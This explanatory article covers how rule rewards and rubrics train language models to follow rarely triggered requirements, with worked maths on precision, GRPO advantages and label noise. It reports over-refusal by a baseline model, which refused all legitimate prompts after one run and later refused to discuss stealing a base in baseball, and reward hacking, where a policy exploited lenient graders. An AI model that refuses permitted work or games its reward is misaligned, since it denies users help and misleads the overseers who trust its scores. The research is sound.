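# Training language models to follow rules that rarely apply: the precision limits of rule rewards

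## Rule rewards and requirements that rarely apply

A rule reward is a training score that measures how well a language model's response follows written rules. A second language model, called the grader, usually checks the response against the rules. Reinforcement learning then uses the score to adjust the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use rule rewards for behaviour that they can describe in a sentence but cannot test with a program, such as declining a request without lecturing the user.

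Many rules of this kind apply in almost every conversation. Others apply only in unusual circumstances, and it is less clear that the same training can teach them reliably. Suppose only one jurisdiction requires chatbots to disclose a certain fact to its residents. A model used worldwide should then disclose it only to that small group of users.

A second example is OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), in which the model should answer requests for criminal advice with a "hard refusal" containing only a brief apology and a statement that it cannot help. If a user asks for methods of self-harm, the model should give a "soft refusal", in which it declines to supply the methods but apologises with empathy, acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help. The same warmth would be out of place after a request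 for malware. Even within self-harm conversations, the right answer can depend on where the user is. Some of the team's annotators preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to a person in another region.

### Trigger, behaviour and the four outcomes

Each of these requirements has a trigger, which is the condition under which it applies, and a behaviour that the model must then show. For the disclosure, the trigger is a user in the right jurisdiction. For the soft refusal, it is a user who wants to harm themselves or asks how to. Each conversation has four possible outcomes, because the trigger is either present or absent and the model either shows the behaviour or does not.

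The table illustrates them with an invented case, using counts for a million conversations. A disclosure is due in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and the model makes it in 95% of the conversations where it is due and in 0.1% of those where it is not.

| | Model discloses | Model does not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure due (100) | 95 correct disclosures | 5 omissions |
| Disclosure not due (999,900) | about 1,000 false triggers | about 998,900 correct silences |

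Adherence, which statisticians call recall, is the share of triggered conversations in which the model does what the rule requires. In the example, it is 95 of 100. The false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered conversations in which the model shows the behaviour anyway, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of all appearances of the behaviour that occur where the rule applies, here 95 of about 1,095, or just under 9%. The model therefore makes more than nine in ten of its disclosures where the rule doesn't apply, even though it errs in only one in a thousand untriggered conversations.

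If $p$ is the trigger rate (the share of conversations in which the trigger is truly present), $a$ the adherence and $f$ the false-trigger rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on $f$. In the example, perfect adherence would raise precision only to about 9.1%. To reach 90% at the original adherence, the model would have to cut false triggers to roughly 1 in 95,000 untriggered conversations.

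How much low precision matters depends on how much harm the behaviour does when it appears where it shouldn't. An unneeded disclosure gives the reader an extra sentence to read and may confuse them about their rights. An unneeded soft refusal is worse, because the model withholds something legitimate. Under the rules of Mu and colleagues, for example, a user who asks for a story whose main character commits suicide should get the story.

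### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Developers used written rules in training before 2024. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, a model judged responses by general principles, such as choosing the less harmful of two. Sparrow, a dialogue agent from the same year, used a model that learned to detect rule violations from more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Mu and colleagues made the rules much narrower and used the grader's judgments directly in the reward during reinforcement learning. Earlier methods had first used the rules to produce training data for a reward model, a separate network that learns from ranked responses to predict which response people would prefer.

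For comparison, the team also trained a model on human safety rankings in the usual way. After the first run, it refused every legitimate prompt in their evaluation set. They traced this to the rankings, where only a third of the legitimate prompts came with an example of an unwanted refusal, so most of the refusals in the reward model's training data were ranked as good answers. Safety data made up only 1% of that training data. The team had to fix the rankings by hand before they could use the model as a baseline.

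Their own pipeline begins with two documents. A "content policy" sorts user requests into areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm in the experiments) and into categories within each area. A "behaviour policy" assigns a response type to each category: hard refusal, soft refusal or compliance. Together, these documents define when each rule applies. An automated classifier labels every training prompt with a response type, and the label determines which rules the response has to meet. From here on, "policy" has only its reinforcement learning meaning, the model under training.

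The rules are built from 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the response criticises the user. Mu and colleagues split the task up this way because they had found that language models classify more accurately when they answer one specific question than when they rate a response against a long, complicated document. The rules state which combinations of propositions are good. Whether some propositions are desirable depends on the response type. For example, encouragement to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard refusal. A conditional requirement looks the same in the reward, since the same sentence earns credit under one label and loses it under another.

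For each proposition, the grader reads the prompt and the response, together with instructions and a few worked examples, and answers yes or no. The pipeline uses the probabilities the grader assigns to those two words, rather than the answer itself, to estimate the probability that the proposition is true. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions by hand against 518 responses they had labelled themselves, and their largest grader reached a mean accuracy of about 94% on that set. From the proposition probabilities, they also computed the probability that a response belonged to each of five quality classes, ranging from "ideal" to "disallowed". Together, the proposition and class probabilities gave 18 to 23 numerical features per response, depending on the response type.

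A linear score combines the features, and the total reward adds this score to that of an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt (no longer the trigger rate), $c$ is the response, $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, with no requests for unsafe content in its training data. By itself, this model does not separate a perfect refusal of a harmful request from a poor refusal or outright compliance, so the second term has to separate them.

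To find the weights, the team generated four responses to each safety prompt. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgemental tone, and a response with the forbidden content. The rules fix the ranking among the four, and the fitting procedure looks for weights under which the total reward reproduces it. It does so by minimising a hinge loss, which for a better response $c_a$ and a worse one $c_b$ is

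$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

averaged over all such pairs. The loss for a pair falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point, and beyond that the fit gains nothing from pushing further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a response containing malware and 1.2 to a clean refusal. The rule term must then favour the refusal by at least 1.8. Since there are only about twenty weights to set, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

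Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the model on this reward. It uses each response's advantage, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline. In PPO, an additional network predicts the expected score, which serves as the baseline. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, keeps any single update from changing the policy too much by using an objective that offers no gain for moving an output's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value.

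Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for the model they trained with rule rewards, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety data and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of responses free of disallowed content and the share of legitimate requests that the model did not refuse, rather than the usual precision and recall. The rule-reward model scored about 97% on both. The model trained on human data produced no disallowed content but refused about 15% of the legitimate requests. In one sampled response, it refused to discuss the best way to steal a base in baseball.

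The rule-reward model's lead over the human-data model is solid, but its 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model could be little more than noise, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8. The difference between those two models is much clearer in a larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. By the team's automated check, 96% of the rule-reward model's responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 69% of the helpfulness-only model's.

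The headline score has a more basic limitation for rare requirements. It comes from human evaluations on 283 prompts that called for compliance and 70 that called for a hard refusal. None called for a soft refusal, so the score doesn't measure whether the model learned the special style for self-harm. Refusals are also common in this set, at about one prompt in five. If the imaginary disclosure were due that often, the model in the table would have a precision above 99% with the same adherence and false-trigger rate.

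According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. It also stresses that developers can easily change a rule by editing the propositions or adding new ones, whereas they might have to collect human feedback again.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

Mu and colleagues wrote one set of rules for each response type. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each training prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging responses. Their two datasets, one for medicine and one for science, hold about 20,000 prompts each. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, giving each rubric 7 to 20 criteria and labeling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

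In the explicit version of the method the grader checks the criteria one by one, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with $c_j$ equal to 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. An essential criterion carried a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. In the implicit version the grader sees the whole rubric and gives a single overall rating. This worked best in their experiments. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it beat a grader that rated responses without any rubric by up to 31% in relative terms.

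One of the weaker variants used the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response is concise, and did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires. A rule that rarely applies is an extreme case, since it sets a requirement for only a few prompts. With prompt-specific rubrics, a developer can add "makes the disclosure" to the few rubrics where it belongs and "makes no disclosure" to others. The grader then doesn't have to work out whether the rule applies, but the person or model writing the rubrics does.

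### Learning from a group of responses

Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had proposed for mathematical reasoning. It dispenses with PPO's additional network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that made the algorithm widely known, gives the purpose as simpler training and lower resource use. For each prompt the policy writes several responses, the rollout group, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this works: with enough samples, the average approximates the reward that the policy can expect on that prompt, which is what the discarded network had to predict. The advantage of response $i$ is

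$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a user who should receive the disclosure. One response includes it and scores 1, and the other three omit it and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the response with the disclosure gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The update makes the first response more likely and the other three less likely, with a limit on step size like PPO's and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The advantage applies to the whole response. The formula doesn't identify the disclosure as the sentence that earned the reward, or the user's location as the reason it did. The policy can learn this only from contrasts across many groups.

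*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all responses in a group succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is then small. A lone success among 16 responses, the group size in the rubric experiments, gets an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each success in an even split. This helps reinforce a behaviour that the policy rarely shows, as long as the behaviour appears at least once in the group. Some later variants lose this effect. Dr. GRPO, for example, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the refinements, removes the division to reduce bias.

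### Practice in 2026

GRPO has since become the most common choice for this kind of training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods. Nine use GRPO or an extension of it, four use PPO or an extension, and the rest convert criteria into preference data or use them to train reward models. Several newer systems revise their criteria during training. For example, OnlineRubrics compares the current policy's outputs with reference outputs at every step and derives new criteria from the differences (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*).

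It is harder to tell how far commercial developers have adopted this. In their survey, Shan and Shao name Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports suggest that rubric-like criteria were used somewhere in training or data preparation. DeepSeek's report mentions rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify, and the GLM-5 report lists criteria for chat and role-play, including consistency over long dialogues. Shan and Shao acknowledge that the documentation is partial, and it doesn't show whether any of these developers trains a rule with a narrow trigger in this way.

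If the grader checks criteria one at a time, grading 16 responses to a prompt against a rubric of 7 to 20 items takes between 112 and 320 separate judgements. Checking every response against a criterion that rarely applies adds many unnecessary judgements, which is one reason to attach it only to the prompts that need it.

The two surveys classify rubrics by where the criteria come from, how detailed they are, what part of the output they address and how they are used in training, but not by how often they apply. Most of the published evidence is accordingly about criteria that are relevant to the prompt at hand. Such experiments seldom expose the difficulties raised by a rule that applies in one conversation in 10,000.

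The first is a sparse signal. At that illustrative rate, a training set of 20,000 ordinary prompts would contain two conversations in which the disclosure is required. The policy learns nothing about the rule even from those two if no response in the group makes the disclosure, because the rule then scores every response the same.

Developers can respond by writing more prompts that contain the trigger, but these prompts won't cover every form the trigger takes in deployment. For example, a user may reveal their location by naming a city, mentioning a local tax form or writing in a regional dialect, and the prompt writers will think of only some of these cues.

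Training on one rule can also interfere with the model's other behaviour. The same parameters produce all of that behaviour, so an update that makes the model more likely to give the disclosure to a user in one country may have the same effect for similar users elsewhere. Training also adds the reward for disclosing to the rewards for brevity, tone and accuracy, so a response can gain on one of these by losing on another.

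## Deciding when the rule applies

Before a rule reward can score a response, a person or a program has to decide whether the rule covers the conversation. Mu and colleagues used a moderation model to decide this, which is a classifier that detects requests for unsafe content. They assume that developers already have one, and warn that those who don't may have to do extra work to get labels, such as writing and tuning instructions for a language model that acts as the classifier.

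Whether a model can be trained to follow a rare requirement depends first on whether it can detect the requirement's trigger. A moderation model can recognise a self-harm conversation from the user's words, but the text may contain no evidence of where the user lives.

### What California's chatbot laws depend on

In October 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots. These are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that talk only about the game. The enacted text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to tell users five things. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* covers four of them and gives January 1, 2026 as the section's effective date.

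| What the operator must provide | Condition | What the model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human | The chatbot's persona and the user's remarks |
| Disclosure that the user is interacting with AI | The operator knows that the user is a minor | Nothing, unless the user mentions an age or the operator supplies it |
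| Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | The operator knows that the user is a minor, and three hours of continuing use have passed | Neither age nor elapsed time, unless the operator supplies them |
| Referral to a crisis service | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The user's words |
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | None, since every user gets it | No decision needed |

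Only the crisis referral has a trigger that normally appears in the conversation. The trigger for the first notice is only partly visible there, since it depends on what a reasonable person would believe. Even if a user jokes about chatting with a robot, the character may be lifelike enough to require the notice. ZwillGen, a law firm, compares this test to requirements in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the European Union. If an operator shows one notice wherever any such law applies, the trigger rates add up, and the rule it trains may no longer be rare.

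The user's location matters because the law defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. It doesn't explicitly limit the required notices to Californians. An operator that wants to limit them this way has to find out where each user is, and a conversation about a break-up or a homework problem rarely shows this.

The duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, but the law does not define "knows". Suppose a user mentions a ninth-grade algebra test. The model may infer that the user is about fourteen, though a teacher or parent could have written the same message. The labelling instructions for this rule have to specify whether such an inference counts as the operator's knowledge, or labellers will give different answers.

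Training on conversations without timestamps can't teach a model when to give the three-hour reminder, because the model can't tell a three-hour session from a twenty-minute one. The law doesn't require the reminder to come from the model, so a timer in the app can issue it instead.

California has since changed the trigger. On September 10, 2026, the governor signed Senate Bill 1119, which deletes the duties that depend on knowing a user is a minor. An operator must now either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The age comes from outside the conversation. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires apps to request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when the user downloads and launches them.

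The starting dates leave a gap. California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the year after signing, so the old duties towards known minors would end on January 1, 2027. The new notices for children start on July 1, 2027. Operators can switch a banner or a timer on and off to match these dates, but a model that has learned to make the old disclosure would keep making it until somebody retrained the model or gave it overriding instructions.

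Some of the new duties concern what the model says. An operator that admits children must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in the child or using excessive flattery. A banner can't prevent these behaviors, and a simple program can't judge whether praise is excessive. Rule rewards suit such requirements well if the operator tells the model the user's age bracket, which it can do in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's first message).

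### When the conversation does not show the trigger

If nothing in the model's input differs between triggered and untriggered users, the model has to treat both groups alike. Its adherence $a$ then equals its false-trigger rate $f$, and the formula for precision reduces to the trigger rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,a} = p$$

In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, the rule applies in 0.01% of cases. Whether the model discloses to everyone or to a random few, only 1 disclosure in 10,000 will be correct. A larger reward or a better grader would not change that.

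The problem can arise even when every label is right. Suppose a developer takes the labels from billing addresses that are not in the policy's input. The reward is then correct in each conversation, but the disclosure raises it on some prompts and lowers it on others that look the same. The policy can only learn whichever behavior earns the higher reward on average. The developer could fix this by putting the user's country into the prompt, in training and in deployment.

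The context often implies the relevant fact without stating it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. The user never states their level, but the rest of the message makes it obvious. The team's rubric writers therefore read several responses and restate in their own words what the user wants before they write any criteria. A spelling, a currency or the name of a school exam can similarly indicate a user's jurisdiction.

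The trigger is similarly only partly visible in the case of the annotators who preferred a US suicide hotline number. A reward model trained on their rankings will tend to favour the US number for everyone.

Mu and colleagues' written rules avoid the question of location. For a soft refusal, they class providing no resources, such as web links, as desirable and asking the user for more information as undesirable. In their example, a user asks how to kill themselves. The helpfulness-only model answered with the number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, and the team marked the answer "less good" because its resources were specific to the US. The answer they marked as ideal expresses sympathy, suggests a mental health professional and gives no number.

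Such a rule is easier to train, because the policy never has to infer the user's location. It also prevents the model from giving a wrong hotline number, but an American in crisis doesn't get the right one either. California's Senate Bill 243 still requires operators to have a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. An operator whose model followed these refusal rules would have to show the referral by other means. Mu and colleagues present their rules as a simplified example, so OpenAI may use different rules in its products.

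### How sure the policy needs to be

When the context gives some evidence about the trigger without settling it, the reward determines how much evidence is enough. Let $q$ be the probability that the trigger is present, given everything in the context. Let $b$ be the reward that the policy gains by disclosing when the disclosure is due, compared with staying silent, and let $c$ be the reward it loses by disclosing when it isn't. The expected gain from disclosing is

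$$q\,b - (1-q)\,c$$

and this is positive exactly when

$$q > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

A policy that maximises expected reward discloses above this threshold and stays silent below it. If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a developer worries mainly about missed disclosures and sets $b=99$ and $c=1$, the threshold falls to 1%, so the policy will disclose even when it is almost 99% sure that the rule doesn't apply. This over-disclosure maximises the expected reward under the developer's chosen values, so it isn't a mistake by the policy. For every disclosure to be at least 90% likely to be correct, $c$ has to be nine times as large as $b$.

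Bayes' rule shows how strong a cue the policy needs. It multiplies the starting odds that a user is triggered by the likelihood ratio, which is the cue's frequency among triggered users divided by its frequency among other users. At the illustrative trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. A cue then needs a likelihood ratio of 101 to bring $q$ to 1%, 9,999 to bring it to 50% and about 90,000 to bring it to 90%. A dialect word that is 200 times as common in the jurisdiction as elsewhere would set off the disclosure under the lopsided reward, but the rule would not apply to about 98% of the users who received it. If the developer has added triggered examples to the training mix, the starting odds in training are higher and weaker cues are enough.

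The law can also make $b$ large relative to $c$. According to LegiScan, a person injured by a violation of Senate Bill 243 can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and the law sets no penalty for an unnecessary notice. Suppose every omission costs the operator $1,000 and each unneeded notice causes ten cents' worth of annoyance, an invented figure. The threshold is then 1 in 10,001, slightly below the trigger rate in the running example, so the operator would do best to disclose to everyone, even with no evidence. This example overstates the legal risk, since only people who suffer an injury can sue.

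Senate Bill 1119 expressly permits something similar by letting operators give all users the children's protections instead of determining their ages. This is a small burden when the protection is a one-sentence notice, but the protections also include a default one-hour limit on continuous sessions, which adults may mind far more.

The training algorithm can also change the threshold. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rollout group, which can cancel the difference between $b$ and $c$. For example, if one of four responses to a triggered prompt makes the disclosure, the rewards are 99, 0, 0 and 0, and the disclosing response gets an advantage of +1.73. If the prompt is untriggered, the rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the disclosing response gets −1.73. The two updates are equally strong, even though the rewards for disclosing differ in size by a factor of 99.

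If nothing else in the reward varies within the groups, the two kinds of update balance when half of the similar-looking prompts are triggered, so the effective threshold is 50% whatever values the developer chose. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and so preserves the intended 1%. In practice other criteria also vary, and the threshold under ordinary GRPO falls between 1% and 50%. A developer who wants a particular threshold has to check it on the trained model.

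The policy may also be able to ask the user. Suppose that asking lowers the reward by $k$ and that the user answers truthfully. Asking is better than staying silent when $q > k/b$, and better than disclosing immediately when $q < 1 - k/c$. With $b=99$, $c=1$ and $k=0.2$, the policy should ask whenever $q$ is between about 0.2% and 80%. A rule against requesting information, like the one for soft refusals, makes $k$ large, so the policy has to decide without asking.

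### Finding rare conversations with an imperfect labeller

Developers face the same uncertainty when they label training prompts. The labeller may be a person or a program, and its sensitivity is the share of triggered conversations that it flags. The table again uses illustrative numbers. It assumes a million conversations, 100 of them triggered, and a labeller with 95% sensitivity.

| Untriggered conversations that the labeller flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
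|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 95,000 | 95 | about 10.5 | 90% |

The calculation for the model's own disclosures also applies to a labeller, but the labeller's errors become training data. With the labeller in the first row, more than 99 of every 100 prompts marked as triggered would be false positives, and training on them would reward the disclosure where it isn't due. Training would also penalise the disclosure in the five triggered conversations that the labeller misses. The policy then learns to disclose in the kinds of conversation that the labeller flags. If the labeller flags every conversation that mentions the jurisdiction, the policy will learn to disclose in all of them, including those with tourists.

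A second check can remove many of the wrong flags. The first labeller flags about 10,100 of the million conversations, few enough for people to read. If a second automatic labeller had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 47% of the conversations flagged by both would be correct flags. Adding a third would raise this to almost 99%, but requiring all three to agree would miss about 14% of the triggered conversations. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because a user who is planning to move to the jurisdiction could mislead all three labellers.

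When Mu and colleagues compared their classifier's labels with human ones, the human labellers agreed on 85% of the prompts that the classifier marked for compliance, 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal and 96% of those it marked for a soft refusal. The last figure is less reassuring for rules that rarely apply, because soft refusals are fairly common in that set. By the human labels, 513 of the 5,871 training prompts, or nearly 9%, call for one.

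A rough calculation suggests that the same classifier could be far less precise with a much rarer trigger. It marked 479 training prompts for a soft refusal. If 96% of these were correct, it found about 460 of the 513 true cases, or 90%, and wrongly flagged about 19 of the other 5,358 prompts, or 0.36%. If the error rates stayed the same but the trigger occurred in only 1 in 10,000 prompts, about 2.4% of its flags would be correct. The true figure would probably be higher, because the safety prompts include boundary cases that are easy to confuse with violations, and most ordinary conversations don't resemble self-harm. But for 90% of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 360.

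The experiment also shows that training can work despite substantial label noise. Human labellers disagreed with the label on about one in seven of the prompts marked for compliance, yet the finished model scored about 97% on both safety and willingness to help. Correct labels far outnumbered wrong ones for every response type in that training set, so the average update was in the right direction. But when the trigger is rare, most of the prompts an ordinary classifier flags are false positives, and more data with the same errors would not help.

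### Errors in grading the response

Once a label marks the disclosure as due, the grader still has to decide whether the response includes it. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their propositions. Mean accuracy rose with grader size, from 43.8% to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%. The second-largest grader had only about 0.5% of the largest one's effective training compute.

These averages hide large differences between propositions. The largest grader was 99.6% accurate on threatening language but only 82.9% accurate on whether a response fully complied with the request. The second-largest grader was right only 10% of the time on whether a refusal contained additional content, while the smallest was right 92%. A developer with a rare rule therefore needs to test the grader on the criterion that the rule uses.

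The total reward was much more reliable than the individual judgements. For soft refusals, it ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 23.2% of comparisons when it used the smallest grader, 1.0% with the second-largest and 0.5% with the largest. The responses in this test were synthetic, with deliberate flaws, so they may have been easier to tell apart than ordinary outputs. The reward also combined about twenty features, and the fitting procedure could give little weight to unreliable ones. A disclosure rule, however, may depend on a single criterion, with no others to compensate for its errors.

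Policies trained with larger graders also refused fewer legitimate requests, while their safety stayed about the same. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mainly encouraged refusal. For a rare rule, the equivalent failure would be a weak grader that teaches the policy to show the behaviour where the rule doesn't apply.

More recent graders make a different error, giving credit for something the response doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this "vacuous credit". In their main example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion is that the model should ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. A developer who wants the policy to ask about an unknown jurisdiction could easily run into this error.

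To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that a grader had judged correct during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything a given criterion required, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact response, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. As a control, they deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, and the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore made some difference, but the graders gave credit without it in most cases.

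Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with either grader raised its training reward, but a panel of three stronger models gave it lower and lower scores. Mehta and colleagues warn of this general risk, since models trained with reinforcement learning readily learn to exploit errors in the reward.

Fan and Yoon also observe that correcting one wrong award can reverse the sign of a response's advantage, though they give no figure for how often this happens. For example, in the earlier group of four responses to a triggered user, the response with the disclosure has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. If the grader wrongly credits one of the three, the scores become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The wrongly credited response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1, so training reinforces leaving out the disclosure, and the correct response's advantage falls from +1.73 to +1.

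A wrong trigger label does more damage than this because it affects the whole group. If the labeller marks the same user as untriggered, the response with the disclosure gets −1.73 and each of the three omissions gets +0.58. Improving the grader would not fix this, since even a perfect grader would consistently apply the wrong rule.

Fan and Yoon try to prevent vacuous credit by having the grader score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, then using the lowest of the three scores. Without these evidence checks, a small model's score fell by 1.22 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 2.59 points on a test with dental X-rays. They ran each training configuration only once, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

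Developers can also find faulty criteria before training starts. Mehta and colleagues describe a procedure in which the person writing a criterion grades a reference response by hand and checks that the grader agrees. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion, which required a poem to avoid alliteration, failed because the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The writer fixed it by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. Mehta and colleagues also recommend including the correct answer in a factual criterion so that the grader doesn't have to recall it. For the disclosure, the criterion could state that the user lives in the jurisdiction, so the grader would only have to check the wording.

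Developers can avoid some labelling errors by writing the triggering fact into the prompt. Fan and Yoon pair each training prompt with a copy that differs in one relevant fact, such as an age of 60 instead of 40. Each version has its own rubric, and they record which criteria stay the same, change or no longer apply. For the disclosure, one version could place the user in the jurisdiction and the other just across the border. The developer then knows both labels without searching a million conversations for the trigger. But training on prompts that name the user's location does little to prepare the policy for conversations where the only clue to location is a local tax form.

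## Why rare requirements give reinforcement learning so little to learn from

Even if every training prompt is labelled correctly and the grader makes no mistakes, training can fail to teach the rule, because reinforcement learning only learns from responses the policy writes. Ordinary training data contain few prompts that require the disclosure, and when one appears, the policy may write eight responses without making the disclosure once. The shortage of these prompts and the shortage of successful responses have different causes, and fixing one often doesn't fix the other.

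### Few triggered prompts

In each training step, the system draws a batch of prompts, has the policy write a rollout group for each, and updates the policy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and two universities, uses batches of 512 prompts, as does the later *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026). A run of 1,000 such steps uses 512,000 prompts. At the illustrative trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, about 51 of them are triggered. The probability that a given step contains none is

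$$(1-0.0001)^{512} \approx 0.95$$

In about 950 of the 1,000 steps, then, the batch contains no prompt that should trigger the disclosure. In nearly all of the other 50, it contains only one, and the update averages over that prompt and 511 untriggered ones.

The 51 prompts may be mostly repeats. The dataset behind *DAPO* has about 17,000 problems, so a run of this length would go through it about 30 times. With an ordinary dataset of that size, the policy would train on the same one or two triggered conversations repeatedly. It could learn to disclose to a user who asks about one tax form without learning to disclose to the jurisdiction's other residents.

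A developer can add more training prompts where the disclosure rule applies, but they only help if the policy sometimes makes the disclosure in response to them.

### Why a group without a success teaches nothing

GRPO computes advantages by comparing the responses in a rollout group, so a criterion on which they all get the same verdict has no effect. *RuACT* (2026), a study from Zhejiang University and Huawei, gives the algebra. Let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if response $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight, and let $Z$ be the sum of the weights. If $\bar{e}_j$ is the share of the group that meets criterion $j$, a response's reward differs from the group average by

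$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j w_j\,(e_{ij} - \bar{e}_j)$$

For that criterion, $e_{ij}$ and $\bar{e}_j$ are both 0 when no response makes the disclosure and both 1 when every response does. Their difference is zero in either case, so a larger weight doesn't change it. The weight also enters $Z$, which shrinks the differences and their standard deviation by the same factor, but that factor cancels when GRPO divides one by the other.

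For example, suppose two criteria, accuracy and disclosure, each have a weight of 1. Two of four responses are accurate and none makes the disclosure, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the developer raises the disclosure's weight to 100, the two accurate responses get a reward of about 0.01 instead of 0.5, but the advantages don't change, so the policy still learns to be accurate and doesn't learn to disclose.

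If the disclosure is the only criterion, all the rewards are equal, so their standard deviation is zero. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that every advantage is then zero and the group provides no learning signal.

How often this happens depends on how often the policy succeeds. If each response independently succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is uniform with probability

$$p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}$$

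a formula that *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose the policy makes the disclosure in 1.13% of its responses to triggered prompts, a figure borrowed from a measurement on medical criteria described below. A group of eight then contains at least one disclosure about 8.7% of the time. Of the 51 triggered groups in the example, about four teach the policy anything about disclosing. Groups of 16 would raise this to eight or nine, at twice the cost of generating responses.

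Each success may also have a limited effect. *DAPO* points out that the usual clipping limit in GRPO and PPO lets a token (a word or part of a word) with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% in one update. If the disclosure depended on a single opening token with a probability of 1.13%, four updates at this limit would bring it to about 2.3%. *DAPO* loosens the upper limit to allow a relative rise of 28% instead of 20%, but four updates would still bring the probability to only about 3%. These figures are rough because clipping doesn't strictly cap the change.

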